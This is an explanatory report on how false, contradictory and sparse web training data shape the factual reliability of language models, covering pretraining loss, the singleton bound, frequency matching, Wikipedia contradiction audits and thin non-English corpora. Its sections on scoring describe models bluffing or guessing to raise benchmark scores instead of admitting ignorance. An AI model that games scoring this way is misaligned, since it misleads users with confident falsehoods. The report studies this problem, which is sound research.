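# False, contradictory and sparse training data and the factual reliability of language models

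## How web text becomes a model's factual knowledge

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. It can answer questions about who wrote a novel or when a king died because its training text contained the answers, usually many times. Most of that text comes from the web, where pages contain false statements, contradict one another and cover many subjects only thinly. Factual reliability is the degree to which a model's statements about the world are true, and to which it declines to answer when it has no good basis for an answer. Defects in the training text lower factual reliability, but so do several other factors, and much of the difficulty in this field lies in distinguishing their effects.

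### From web pages to a base model

A model's corpus is the body of text developers train it on. Many corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a nonprofit of the same name has collected since 2008. The archive now exceeds ten petabytes, and the November 2026 crawl alone collected 2.2 billion pages. According to Common Crawl, a Mozilla Foundation study found that at least 64 percent of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 had filtered versions of the archive in their training data. The archive supplied more than 80 percent of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020. The crawler chooses pages largely by their position in the web's network of links, which is at best a weak sign of whether a page is true. Developers then use quality filters, which are rules or trained classifiers, to select the documents that stay in the corpus.

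Software next cuts the text into tokens, short strings that may be whole words or fragments. The name DEEPSEEK, for instance, can become D, EEP, SEE and K, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The quantity that this process minimises is the cross-entropy loss, which for a text of $n$ tokens is

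$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}).$$

The actual next token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01. The formula includes no measure of whether the text is true, so it applies in the same way to a sentence from a hoax site as to one from an encyclopedia.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Its factual knowledge consists of conditional probabilities. For example, training on a sentence that names Biden as US president in 2024 raises the probability of "Biden" after the words that precede the name (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025, *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms*). Pretraining typically keeps no record of which site a statement came from or when someone wrote it. Later stages, called post-training,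 teach the model to follow instructions, reason and decline questions. Developers and researchers can also resume pretraining a finished model on new text, which is called continual pretraining.

### How repetition stores a fact

A language model learns very little from a single mention of a fact. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) observed this directly in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed training on partly trained versions of OLMo, a model whose training data are public, and added passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Each time the model trained on a passage, the probability it gave the correct phrase jumped, then fell as training continued on other text. The jumps were larger in a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable internal numbers) than in one with 1 billion. Ten exposures, spaced 100 training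 steps apart, produced a cumulative gain. If so, a fact that appears too rarely loses most of each gain before its next mention, which would explain why models do badly on rarely stated facts.

In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with 2,048 invented facts, such as that a spice called Arqous comes from celery stalks. As the models saw a fact more often, their accuracy on four-choice English questions rose from 34 percent, somewhat above blind guessing, to 96 percent. It rose fastest over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off near 1,000. These counts come from models of 360 million parameters and should not be applied to commercial systems. In a model trained on English and Arabic, an exposure in the other language helped less than 1 percent as much as one in the language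 of the question, and about 6 percent as much in a 7-billion-parameter model. This result probably matters more in practice, because it means a fact stated on thousands of English pages can still be effectively rare for a model answering in Arabic.

Controlled studies reviewed in *Facts in Stats* (2025) indicate that to recall a fact, a model must see it stated in varied ways, not just repeated in one wording. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, distinguish knowing that Paris is the capital of France from remembering one sentence that says so. They trained models on biographies of invented people and tested them on phrasings that the models had not seen for that person. The models first learned general statistics, such as how common each birthplace was. Performance then stalled, for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people,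 before the models began to link individuals to their own details. At that point they also began to make overconfident predictions about people who had never appeared in the training text. No biography contained a falsehood, so bad data cannot have caused these errors.

A falling loss does not guarantee better recall either. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) put a 1-billion-parameter Llama model through 100 passes of continual pretraining on the same documents. The model's prediction of the text kept improving before levelling off, but its recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed.

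### Three defects in the text

The simplest defect in training data is a false source. Many web pages repeat the false claim that people use only ten percent of their brains, and a model that predicts web text well will give that sentence a fair probability. An imitative falsehood is a false answer that a model gives because people often write it. The test TruthfulQA was built to provoke these errors. Some falsehoods are isolated slips, while others are coherent errors, which follow one consistent rule or story across many documents, as a conspiracy theory does. When experimenters plant falsehoods in training text, the number or share of false documents is called the dose.

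Sources can also contradict each other. If two fan sites give different birth years for an actor, at least one must be wrong. Accurate pages can disagree too if they were written at different times. Ye and colleagues point out that pages crawled in 2020 name Boris Johnson as the British prime minister, while pages from 2022 may name Rishi Sunak. Pretraining raises the probability of every answer in the text and has no step that chooses between them. A model does frequency matching if it gives each competing answer a probability equal to its share in the corpus. If 70 of 100 pages give the actor's birth year as 1961, such a model gives 1961 a probability of 0.7, regardless of the true year.

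Sparse sources are the hardest defect to notice, because the text contains nothing to correct. A sparse fact is one that few documents in the corpus state, such as the name of a town's deputy treasurer that appears once, in the minutes of a council meeting. Together, such facts form the "long tail". Kalai and colleagues contrast Einstein's birthday, which appears all over the web, with birthdays that appear only in an obituary. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. They derive a lower bound on a base model's errors from the singleton rate, which is the share of facts of one kind that appear exactly once in the corpus.

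False, contradictory and sparse training data often occur together. A data void is a subject with so little reliable text that poor sources dominate. A single false page about such a subject may make up most of the model's training data on it.

### Errors with other origins

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a model, whatever its cause. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) treats noisy, outdated or contradictory data as one of several contributors, which arise during pretraining, post-training and use.

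A model may also learn a fact too weakly to produce it when asked, even if the corpus states the fact correctly and the model has stored it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the missing answer. Then they asked about the fact without the passage, in two wordings and in both directions (where Oasis played their first show, and who played their first show there). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but failed to recall 26 to 34 percent of them directly, and 11 to 12 percent even when allowed to reason first. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 percent of facts from the least visited pages and 99.5 percent from the most visited, but it directly recalled only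 63 percent of the stored facts from the least visited pages, compared with 85 percent from the most visited.

This is good evidence that a model can answer wrongly about an obscure subject even when the relevant text was in its training data. It is weaker evidence about the most obscure subjects, because Wikipedia is a favoured training source and even its less visited pages are far better covered than the minutes of a council meeting. The passage may also have helped a model to infer some answers that it had not stored, although the researchers tried to remove guessable ones. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) similarly distinguishes errors that persist whatever one changes at the time of asking from errors on facts that the same model gets right when the question is reworded.

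Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They argue that post-training aimed at such scores rewards bluffing, and they propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds 90 percent. When the training data doesn't give the model the treasurer's name, the habit of guessing leads it to give a false one.

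Many chatbots retrieve documents when asked a question and answer from them, so a false page can cause a wrong answer even if the model's training text was accurate. Retrieval can also supply facts that the training text lacked. Studies have found that it reduces hallucination, but the incentive to guess remains when the search finds nothing useful.

### Measuring factual reliability

To isolate what training put into a model, testers ask for closed-book answers, which the model gives from what it stored, without looking anything up. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, built *AA-Omniscience* for this purpose, with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics and an instruction to answer only when confident. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in millions of British thermal units per ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct,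 "28.0" is incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty is an abstention. With $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ as the numbers of answers in these four classes, the main measures are

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}, \qquad \text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

The hallucination rate is the share of false answers among the questions that a model failed to get right, not among all questions. GPT-5 answered 39 percent of questions correctly, the joint highest accuracy at the launch in 2025. Its hallucination rate of 81 percent applies to the other 61 percent, so it gave about 49 false answers per 100 questions. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36 percent correctly but had the highest net score because it gave fewer false answers.

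Scores have since risen a great deal. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 leads as of December 2026 with 79 percent accuracy and a net score of 67. Those figures imply about 12 false answers per 100 questions, and that the model gives a false answer more than half the time when it lacks the correct one. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate on the list, at 4 percent. A low rate alone does not show that a model knows much, since a model that abstained from every question would have a rate of zero.

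A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, just as a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) argues that grading answers only as right or wrong misses calibration, because a confident error and a suitably hedged one get the same mark. Base models tend to be well calibrated, and OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions show calibration getting worse after post-training. But pretraining encourages calibration to the corpus, not to the facts, so a well-calibrated base model may give a popular misconception a probability of 0.7 because 70 percent of pages repeat it.

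Training experiments often compare the probability a model gives to a true completion with the probability it gives to a false one, instead of having the model generate an answer. This works on base models, which may not answer questions properly, and it detects small shifts long before any answer changes. Researchers have to correct for length, since longer completions tend to get lower probabilities. The measure can also overstate how well a model can recall facts. Calderon and colleagues found that models could pick the right answer to a reversed question from a list and still fail to produce it on their own.

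### What each kind of evidence can show

Theorists derive the errors that must follow from stated assumptions about the data and the learner. Their results can cover models nobody has built yet, but hold only as far as the assumptions do. Kalai and colleagues assume training text without errors. They expect real error rates to be higher, and they do not formally analyze copied falsehoods.

An audit of a corpus counts things such as how many pages repeat a myth or how many documents mention a person. These counts show what a model could have learned, and researchers compare them with the model's answers to find out what it did learn. Such correlational studies have the advantage of using real models and real text, but the counts are easy to get wrong. Gaber and colleagues suspect that earlier work overcounted, because a page can name a person without stating the fact in question. *From Data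 to Knowledge* (2025) raises the possibility that counts also miss relevant text, because a model may be able to infer a fact from text that never states it. *LMEnt* (2025), which traces mentions of people, places and things through a pretraining corpus, reports that frequency alone does not determine which facts a model learns and forgets.

Controlled training removes most of this doubt, since the experimenter sets the dose and holds the rest of the training fixed. But the computing it requires limits the scale of these experiments. A single 7-billion-parameter run by Gaber and colleagues took at least 12,000 hours of processor time on specialised chips, so they did only one run per condition. Researchers usually have to extrapolate to judge whether a dose that misleads a small model would also mislead a much larger one.

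In field tests, researchers question chatbots that people actually use. The tests measure what users receive, including the effects of post-training and retrieval, so researchers can seldom trace a false answer to the corpus. In curation trials, they train matched models on the corpus before and after filtering or rewriting it, then compare the models' answers. These trials come closest to the decision a developer faces, but the cause of a change in accuracy can still be unclear. A filter that removes unreliable pages also removes the true statements on them and shifts the mix of subjects, so the change may result as much from lost coverage as from the removal of falsehoods.

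## What theory says about errors from sparse and contradictory data

Kalai and colleagues prove that sparse training text can cause a base model to make false statements even if all of the text is true, as long as it leaves out some facts and those facts follow no pattern. Contradictory text needs a different and much simpler argument, which follows directly from the formula for the training loss.

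### Judging a statement and generating one

Kalai and colleagues showed that even with a clean training corpus, a model must make errors if it is good at the task of pretraining, which is to match the probabilities of real text, including text the model has not seen. They did this by comparing generation with an easier task, judging whether a given text is valid. Their result is limited to models that are good at pretraining because a model can avoid errors by doing that task badly. For example, a model that always answers "I don't know" or recites a random training document makes no false statements.

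Take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts $V$ and errors $E$. Half the items in the judging test come from real text, which the theory assumes to be entirely valid, and the other half are random picks from $E$. Any language model can take this test. It labels a text valid if it gives the text a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, and labels it an error otherwise. Write $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ for the share of test items the model labels wrongly (the letters stand for "is it valid") and $\text{err}$ for the probability that a text it generates is false. Then

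$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a birthday, which has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model assigns to all texts above the threshold and the frequency of those texts in real writing.

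The proof deals separately with texts above and below the threshold. The model generates each false text above the threshold with a probability of more than $1/|E|$. Each makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the test error. Below the threshold, the test errors are true texts misclassified as false. Suppose these make up 20 percent of real writing, and so 10 percent of the test. A calibrated model must also generate below-threshold texts about 20 percent of the time. Each such text has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so the valid ones together make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of the output. Nearly all of that 20 percent is therefore false, which is about twice the 10 percent test error.

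Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. If the texts above the threshold make up 80 percent of real writing and the model gives them only 70 percent of its probability, scaling up their probabilities slightly would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss under this scaling is exactly $\delta$, so a model at a minimum of the loss has a $\delta$ of zero, provided it is flexible enough to make the adjustment. The bound does not constrain the reciting model because that model's $\delta$ is large. It gives all its probability to texts it has seen and none to true statements missing from its corpus.

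A model can fail the judging test because the facts have no pattern or because the model is a poor fit for the pattern. Trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, are an example of a poor fit because they predicted each word from only the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so a trigram model gives "her mind" the same probability after either opening, and likewise "his mind". If the two openings are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time, however good its training data.

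### The singleton bound

For facts without a pattern, the size of the error depends on what share of them the corpus leaves out. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) calls these arbitrary facts and gives the example of a sentence about a woman named Alexa Wilkins who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. No rule predicts it, so a model that has not read it cannot tell it from thousands of equally plausible sentences about other people and lunches. Systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, follow a rule that a model can learn and apply to numbers it has never seen.

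One can't directly count the facts a corpus lacks, but one can estimate them. If a corpus has 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it, then removing one statement at random has a 200 in 1,000 chance of leaving the corpus without that person's birthday. So about 20 percent of further birthday statements from the same source should concern people whose birthdays the corpus does not give. Statisticians call this share the missing mass. Alan Turing devised the estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

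A calibrated base model has to leave about 20 percent of its probability for these unseen birthdays. It has no basis for choosing a date for them, so it is right once in 365 tries, and its overall error rate is about $0.2 \times 364/365$, or 19.9 percent. This is the basis for the claim that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of them wrong. The 20 percent is illustrative and was not measured from any corpus.

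Kalai and Vempala did not consider questions or the option to decline. Kalai and colleagues added both. With $N$ training examples, each pairing a question $c$ with a response, the singleton rate $\text{sr}$ is the number of questions that receive an answer exactly once, divided by $N$. If $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, then with a probability of at least 99 percent

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

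For birthdays, the second term is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. The third term accounts for chance in which facts enter the corpus, and it matters more than readers of the popular summary of the result would expect. With 100 million training examples, it is 1.5 points, so a perfectly calibrated model has a guaranteed minimum error rate of 18 percent. With one million examples, it is nearly 12 points, and the guaranteed minimum is about 8 percent. The expected error rate is about 20 percent in both cases. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner whose error rate is at most slightly above the singleton rate, so no proof could raise the bound by much.

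The singleton rate is a share of statements, not of people. In the corpus of 1,000 statements, the 800 that are not singletons might all concern ten celebrities. Then 200 of the 210 people, or 95 percent, would appear only once, while the singleton rate would still be 20 percent. The error rate is also weighted by how often each question comes up in text, so someone who asks a base model only about obscure people should expect an error rate far above the singleton rate.

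The learner that nearly attains the bound memorises every birthday it has seen, including those it saw only once, and errs only on people it never saw. Singletons matter in the theory because they are used to estimate how much is missing from the training data. Real models should get many singletons wrong as well, because the experiments of Chang and colleagues indicate that models retain little from a single mention.

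More text does not necessarily solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many power-law distributions, where a few items are very common and most are rare, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once no matter how large the sample grows. For example, public meeting notes keep adding unremarkable facts that no other page repeats. Developers also remove duplicate pages, which can leave a copied fact that appears only once.

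The contrast cases fit the theory only partly. Country capitals appear many times, so their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Books and articles should also have a low rate, because publishers and authors list them in many places, yet language models are well known for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one explanation, since a model's parameters must encode much more than titles. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) develops a similar theory, in which errors come from limited memory in a closed world rather than from unseen facts. A low singleton rate therefore removes only one cause of error.

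### What training does with contradictory sources

Suppose that 60 percent of the pages that date a certain bridge say it opened in 1931, and 40 percent say 1932. A model that gives 1931 a probability of $q$ and 1932 the rest has an average loss, per mention of the date, of

$$L(q) = -0.6 \ln q - 0.4 \ln(1-q).$$

The slope of this curve is $-0.6/q + 0.4/(1-q)$, which is zero only at $q = 0.6$. The curve bends upwards everywhere, so this is the minimum, with a loss of 0.673. Splitting the probability evenly gives a loss of 0.693. A model that is 90 percent sure of 1931 has a loss of 0.984, because its loss is high on every page that gives 1932. With any number of competing answers, the same calculation gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the mentions, which is frequency matching.

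The answer the user sees then depends on how the software chooses from the probabilities. It can sample, which gives 1931 six times in ten, or it can always choose the most likely answer, 1931.

| Pages with the true date | Correct when sampling | Correct when taking the likeliest answer | Correct by majority of 11 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 60 percent | 100 percent | 75 percent |
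| 40 percent | 40 percent | 0 percent | 25 percent |

Taking the most likely answer thus removes every error when the truth is in the majority, but gives the wrong answer every time when it is not. Taking a majority vote over many samples has nearly the same effect. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, as the number of samples grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches one if the correct answer is more probable than the incorrect one, and zero if it is less probable.

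A model that gives the most likely answer can be right even when most pages are wrong. Suppose 40 of 100 pages give the true date. If the other 60 are spread evenly over six false years, each false year appears on only 10 pages and the model answers correctly. If all 60 copy the same error, it answers wrongly. Scattered errors are therefore much less harmful to such a model than a shared one. A model that samples its answers errs 60 percent of the time in both cases. Filtering out copied errors corrects the most likely answer only if it leaves fewer false pages than true ones. Removing a quarter of the copied errors would leave 45 false pages against 40 true ones, so the most likely answer would still be wrong. Removing half would leave 30 false pages and correct it.

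The derivation assumes that nothing in the surrounding text helps the model predict which date will follow. If encyclopedias nearly always give 1931 and travel blogs usually give 1932, the loss is lowest when the model matches the frequencies within each kind of text. It could then assign 1931 a high probability after an encyclopedic opening and a low probability after one typical of a travel blog, even though the overall split is 60 to 40. A user's plain question resembles neither opening, and the formula does not determine which kind of text will influence the answer more.

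Real models also have limited capacity, which may favour the truth. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) notes that models trained on contradictory text tend to prefer the correct answer, which frequency matching cannot explain when correct and incorrect answers are equally common. Minimising the cross-entropy loss is equivalent to finding the shortest encoding of the text. Errors with no pattern take more bits to encode than correct answers that follow a compact rule, as in arithmetic. On this account, a coherent error would not be penalised in this way, because it also follows a rule. The argument makes most sense for systematic facts. An opening date follows no rule, whether true or false, so compression does little to favour the true one. Training experiments are needed to measure how far models depart from frequency matching in practice.

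No one has properly combined the singleton bound with the frequency-matching result. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, say that assuming every observed statement is true is a significant simplification, but they expect the conclusions to hold, and perhaps to become stronger, without that assumption.

 

In their framework, a fact is any statement that the source of the corpus can produce, so a false statement on a web page counts as a fact, and a model that repeats it is not hallucinating. This definition leaves out errors that a model copies from false data. As a rough example, suppose that 20 percent of the probability belongs to unseen birthdays and that 10 percent of the birthday statements in the corpus are false. A frequency-matching model would err on nearly all of the 20 percent and on a tenth of the remaining 80, or about 28 percent in total. This is arithmetic under simple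 assumptions, not a theorem.

### How far the assumptions hold

Critics have examined the assumption of calibration more than any other. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) infers that a calibrated model cannot do better than the singleton rate, but a miscalibrated one might. Das and Srivastava define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data, and prove that innovation leads to hallucination with high probability, whether or not the model is calibrated. Miscalibration therefore helps only if it moves probability from unseen statements back to statements in the training data. One of Kalai and Vempala's results became uninformative for very large corpora, which left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava show that more data alone does not eliminate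 it in a model that innovates.

These proofs also assume that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, which is nearly correct for birthdays but plainly wrong for science. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) points out that this assumption would make discovery practically impossible for any learning algorithm. The paper replaces it with a frontier of candidate statements that the data make plausible but do not settle. If each candidate on the frontier has a one in ten chance of being true, a model should produce one discovery for every nine falsehoods there.

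To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects, and varied the share of training facts that appeared only once (singletons). More singletons led to more discoveries in two families of models. The link weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated, as the theory predicts. Because the experiments measured discoveries, they support the bound on errors only indirectly. Simulations by Miao and Kearns support it more directly, and Uzunoglu and colleagues cite them as showing that hallucination varies with the novelty of the training set as predicted. The bound is hard to check for commercial models, since one would have to recognise every paraphrase of a fact before counting it as a singleton.

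Allowing a base model to answer "I don't know" prevents fewer errors than one might hope. Kalai and colleagues count this as a valid response and allow the corpus to contain many examples of it. But a calibrated model declines only as often as its training text does, and otherwise it produces a date. Adding admissions of ignorance to the corpus does not teach the model to use them specifically for people who don't appear there.

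After pretraining, the bound no longer applies, because developers can deliberately break calibration in post-training. This is the main point in the dispute over whether hallucination is inevitable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that a model would need an infeasible amount of data to get every arbitrary fact right, so nobody can eliminate hallucination on open-ended questions. Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample, a program with a database of answers and a calculator that says "I don't know" to everything else. Both sides seem to be right, since no corpus lets a model answer every question correctly, but a model can decline to answer. To avoid error it has to decline often, and how often depends on how sparse the corpus is.

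### Why scoring keeps models guessing

Finished models seldom decline to answer, even when they could. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the tests used to evaluate models, most of which give no credit for admitting ignorance. On such a test, even a blind guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while declining scores zero. Declining is therefore never the best choice, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

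A leaderboard that counts only correct answers ranks OpenAI's o4-mini above the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, although o4-mini made almost three times as many errors. Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini answered 24 percent of questions correctly and 75 percent incorrectly, and declined to answer 1 percent. gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent incorrectly, and declined to answer 52 percent.

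Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested whether stating the penalty in the question changes this. They ran four models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with and without a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice, compares its two answers, and declines to answer if they disagree. Each error rate below is the difference between the published scores with and without a one-point penalty.

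| Model | Correct, without and with safeguard | Incorrect, without and with safeguard | Score when the question states a one-point penalty, without and with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 0.14, 0.17 |

The safeguard cut errors for every model, but it also lowered accuracy, the usual headline measure, so a developer who prioritized that measure would reject it. When the questions stated the penalty for wrong answers, the safeguard raised every score. At stated penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question. This is good evidence that the models were overconfident, but weaker evidence for the larger claim that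 scoring makes hallucination persist, because the researchers changed the questions and not the training. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that performs well when told the penalty may still guess when uncertain in ordinary use.

Declining when unsure works less well against errors from false and contradictory data. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a wrong answer need not be a random guess, since models also reproduce familiar human misconceptions. Under the two-answer safeguard, a model that guesses at an unseen birthday will give the same date twice only once in 365 tries, so it nearly always declines. On the bridge with a 60 to 40 split, a model that samples its answers will give the same answer twice 52 percent of the time. If the truth is in the minority, 36 of those 52 percentage points are false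 answers. If 95 percent of pages repeat one falsehood, the model gives the false answer twice about 90 percent of the time, and its confidence of 0.95 clears even a threshold of 0.9. Post-training does reduce some copied errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, according to Kalai and colleagues. But a rule for declining when unsure cannot do this alone, because a frequency-matching model is highly confident in a falsehood that nearly every page repeats.

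## Audits of what training corpora contain

How often a model errs depends on quantities such as the share of pages that repeat a falsehood. Theorists have to assume values for these quantities, while auditors try to measure them in real text. Nobody can read billions of pages, so auditors use methods that do not count false statements directly. They carefully check a small random sample, count pages from sources they already distrust, or run an automatic detector over millions of documents and correct for its mistakes.

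### Contradictions within Wikipedia

English Wikipedia is close to a best case, because volunteers check it and most of the web has no such editors. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many facts in English Wikipedia conflict with a statement elsewhere in it. For example, the article on Oscar Niemeyer gives the architect Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's own article gives a birth date in February 1902, which would make him 34. For the estimate, a language model split the text of a copy from November 1, 2024 into short statements that can be checked separately.

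People are good at judging such conflicts but slow at finding them, so Semnani and colleagues built a search system called CLAIRE. Given a fact, CLAIRE uses a language model to retrieve related passages, compare them with the fact and decide what to look up next. It can also check whether two passages concern different people of the same name, or explain a technical term. It then scores the likelihood of a conflict from 0 to 1, and a person decides whether there is one. The repeated searching matters because some conflicts appear only when one reads several pages together. For example, one article dates the first decipherable Egyptian sentence to the 28th century BC. Another places that sentence on a seal impression from the tomb of Seth-Peribsen, and a third dates the impression to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th century.

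Semnani and colleagues drew 700 facts at random from the encyclopedia. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them, and human checkers confirmed 23, or 3.3 percent of the sample, with a 99 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 5.0 percent. Across the whole encyclopedia, that would mean between 38 million and 122 million contradicted facts. The researchers call their estimate a lower bound because CLAIRE misses some conflicts. It probably misses quite a few, since on a test set of difficult cases it scored a contradicted fact above an uncontradicted one only 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random scores.

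Wikipedia's true error rate could be lower or higher than 3.3 percent, the share of sampled facts that another article contradicts. It could be lower because the sampled fact may be the correct one of the conflicting pair, and higher because errors that no other article contradicts are not counted.

A random sample would have supplied too few contradictions to study their kinds, so the researchers built a second collection, WikiCollide. They drew its facts from articles that Wikipedia's editors treat as especially important and filtered them to raise the proportion of likely contradictions. Of the 955 facts in the collection, 331 contradict something else in Wikipedia.

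| Type of contradiction | Share of the 331 cases |
|---|---|
| Numbers that differ by one unit, often a year | 23.0 percent |
| Numbers that differ by more | 31.7 percent |
| Statements that logically exclude each other | 17.5 percent |
| Different definitions of a term | 10.6 percent |
| Dates, durations or the order of events | 7.9 percent |
| Confused names, categories or places | 9.3 percent |

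Because of the filter, these proportions may not hold for Wikipedia as a whole. If they roughly do, most of its contradictions are about numbers and dates, where a model usually has no rule for determining which version is right.

Semnani and colleagues give rates by subject, from 17.7 percent in history and 16.9 percent in everyday life down to 9.4 percent in technology and 5.6 percent in mathematics. These figures are hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 3.3 percent. An appendix describes them as potentially inconsistent claims, which suggests that they include flags nobody confirmed. The 44 flagged facts are also too few to divide among many subjects. History may well be worse than mathematics, but the percentages are not reliable.

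The contradictions also carry over into tests. In AmbigQA, a set of questions meant to have unique answers, 4.0 percent of the answers conflict with another Wikipedia article. In FEVEROUS, a set of claims for testing fact-checking software, another part of Wikipedia contradicts 7.3 percent of the claims marked as supported. A model can therefore lose a point for repeating what Wikipedia states. Disputed answers hardly matter for a model that gets half the questions wrong, but they could account for most of the errors of one that gets 95 percent right.

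### Thin coverage outside English

Corpora in less widely used languages have more basic problems. In *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer and colleagues manually checked 205 single-language corpora from five public datasets. At least 15 contained no usable text, and in a significant share, fewer than half of the sentences were acceptable. For *Does Corpus Quality Really Matter for Low-Resource Languages?* (2022), native Basque speakers rated 100 documents from each of three corpora without knowing each document's source. They rated mC4 and CC100, two automatically collected web corpora, far below a curated crawl.

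Such checks need people who know the language, and for most languages such people are hard to find. The audit in *GlotCC* (2024), which presents a web corpus for minority languages, sampled up to 20 pages in each of 653 languages. When the auditors didn't recognise a language, they looked for clues such as a country flag, a contact address or a language code in the URL. This method can establish whether a page is in the right language, but not whether its content is true.

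Non-English Wikipedias contain many near-identical articles. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) applied filters meant for messy web text to every edition except the English one. The filters removed 29 percent of articles and 12 percent of characters, mostly because the articles were near-copies of one another. The edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, lost 80 percent of its 6.1 million articles. By an earlier estimate, bots wrote 99 percent of that edition. The Yoruba edition lost almost 60 percent of its articles to a filter for exact copies, and many of these consisted of a single word meaning "Reference". In Assamese, the article on Alexander Fleming was mostly a direct copy of the English text, which Tatariya and colleagues connect with machine translation tools. They consider machine-translated text generally hard to detect without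 a human reader.

The number of articles is therefore a poor measure of how much a language edition covers. It is also a poor guide to quality. Some large editions, such as the Swedish and Vietnamese ones, fell into the lower quality tiers, while 113 editions in languages with very little digital text reached the top tier.

Some near-copies still contain useful facts. In Pangasinan, another Philippine language, the articles on Central Visayas, the Ilocos Region and Central Luzon share one template and differ in little more than the name, population, number of households and area. A filter treats them as copies, but those figures may appear nowhere else in Pangasinan. Removing the articles therefore deletes sparse facts along with the repeated text. Tatariya and colleagues found that models trained on the filtered text did about as well as before, or better, but they tested skills such as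 sorting texts by topic and understanding a passage, and these tests would not detect the loss of a population figure.

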